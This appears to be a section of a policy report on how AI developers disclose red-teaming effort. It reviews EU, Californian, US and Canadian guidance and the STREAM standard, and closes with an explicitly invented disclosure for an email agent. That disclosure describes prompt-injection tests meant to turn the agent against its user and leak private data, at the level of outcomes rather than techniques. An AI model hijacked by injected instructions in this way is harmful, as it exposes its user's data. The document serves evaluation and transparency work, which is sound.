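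In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI accept that much research has aimed at the wrong problems. They want testers to start from what a particular product must not do, and to describe the attackers' motives, resources and access. They also recommend testing safeguards both separately and together, to see whether each one stops attacks the others miss.

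*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes a middle position. It calls red teaming a necessary but small part of the tools that AI security needs, and criticises current efforts for focusing on technical flaws in models.

The practitioners make a good case that red teaming finds real problems, and Feffer and colleagues agree. But finding problems doesn't show that products with more red-teaming hours break less often, and that evidence is needed to answer Herley's complaint about security claims that nobody can refute.

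### What the rules ask for in 2026

The main EU text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, its chairs describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with obligations under the AI Act.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), Appendix 3 of the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). An hour count can't establish any of these.

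The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mainly requires developers to disclose results. According to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, developers of the most advanced models must publish transparency reports that include the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators. DWT contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which developers disclose such information directly to regulators. Most prompt injection probably falls outside the assessments California requires, because harms like a stolen bank statement are not catastrophic.

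FPF's *California's SB 53* adds that developers must publish the report before they deploy a model. They must also publish a safety framework, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by including annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

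Under STREAM, the voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, developers report effort, method and result. For full marks, a developer that tried to bypass a model's safeguards must describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example by stating the time spent. In the sample answer, an internal red team spent six weeks, or 240 person-hours, developing 47 jailbreaking techniques and 42 other ways around the safeguards. That is the equivalent of one person working full-time, so the duration alone could make the effort look larger than it was.

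STREAM also calls for developers to report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the results are, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. The standard covers automated and written tests of chemical and biological knowledge rather than red teaming, though McCaslin and colleagues think many of the same considerations apply.

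*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the STREAM reporting standard with three model reports from spring 2025. The standard did not exist yet, so the developers could not have written those reports to satisfy its checklist. Later comparisons won't have that advantage, because a reporting standard can also become a target that developers write to.

US guidance is voluntary and concentrates on method and result. CAISI, the government centre within NIST that tested Fable 5's safeguards, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. In January 2026 the centre published a draft guide to running and reporting automated benchmarks, and said it expected to cover other kinds of test later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes that draft. NIST's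 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the next one, which is about measuring how much AI helps people to do things.

The centre's most relevant advice for buyers of agents comes from its experiments with prompt injection, which NIST calls agent hijacking. The centre recommends that testers keep adapting their attacks to new systems, examine success rates for each task as well as overall, and try each attack more than once.

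The international network, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, left red teaming out of its July 2026 guide. In a related ISED post on evaluations of every kind, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to publish their purpose, method, exact version tested, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, they should add that the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. UK AISI reports similar advice from the network, including that policymakers should be able to understand the conclusions.

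The official guidance is therefore thinnest for red teaming, which is the testing vendors most often describe in hours. The Canadian post also warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming, which is a good reason to ask for several connected facts instead of a single total of hours.

### A worked disclosure

Suppose the vendor of an email agent says it did "thousands of hours of red teaming". A more useful statement could read as follows (the product and all the numbers are invented).

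> Thirty outside testers, ten security professionals and 20 beginners, used prompt injection to try to turn our email agent against its user. Each worked 100 hours in June and July 2026, and they made 60,000 attempts in total. They used the agent as customers do, with all safeguards on and no internal documents, except that we did not suspend their accounts. They attacked through emails and attachments, not through calendar invitations or other apps. They found two critical breaks, in which private data left the account without the user's approval, along with seven serious and 31 minor ones. Professionals found both critical breaks. We fixed the critical and serious breaks by adding a filter, without retraining the model. We then repeated each of those nine attacks 50 times, and none worked. In August, six other professionals spent 100 hours each attacking version 4.2, which is now on sale,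 under the same conditions. They found no critical breaks and one serious one, which we have not yet fixed. An outside auditor checked the hours and the severity grades.

| Field | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| Version | The August results apply to the product on sale, and the earlier ones to its predecessor |
| Testers | Professionals found one critical break per 500 hours, and beginners found none in 2,000 |
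| Access | The results are for attackers without inside knowledge, who in real use would also risk losing their accounts |
| Budget | The test can't rule out attacks that take one person more than 100 hours to develop |
| Scope | Nothing follows about calendar invitations, other apps or jailbreaks |
| Findings by severity | Before the fixes, a critical break took about $100,000 of professional time at $200 an hour |
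| Fixes | The model is unchanged, so earlier tests of the model itself still apply |
| Retest of old attacks | Each of the nine probably now works less than 6% of the time |
| Search for new attacks | Similar professionals would find at most about one critical break per 200 hours |
| Audit | Readers don't have to rely on the vendor alone for the hours and grades |

The 6% and the one break per 200 hours both come from the rule of three, applied to 50 failed repetitions and 600 clean hours respectively. A reader who assumed all 3,600 hours were clean would have calculated one critical break per 1,200 hours, which is six times too optimistic.

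The statement also lets readers see how little the August test shows about the fixes. At the earlier rate of one critical break per 500 hours, professionals would have a 30% chance of finding none in 600 hours, even if the new filter did nothing against unfamiliar attacks. A vendor that wanted stronger evidence could pay for another 900 hours. Without any improvement, the chance of finding no critical breaks in all 1,500 hours would be 5%.

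Criminals who read the statement would learn that version 4.2 has a serious weakness, but not how to exploit it. The vendor might reasonably withhold that one sentence for a few weeks while it prepares a fix. The Canadian post recommends keeping details that would help attackers out of public reports and sending them securely to the developer or trusted government bodies.
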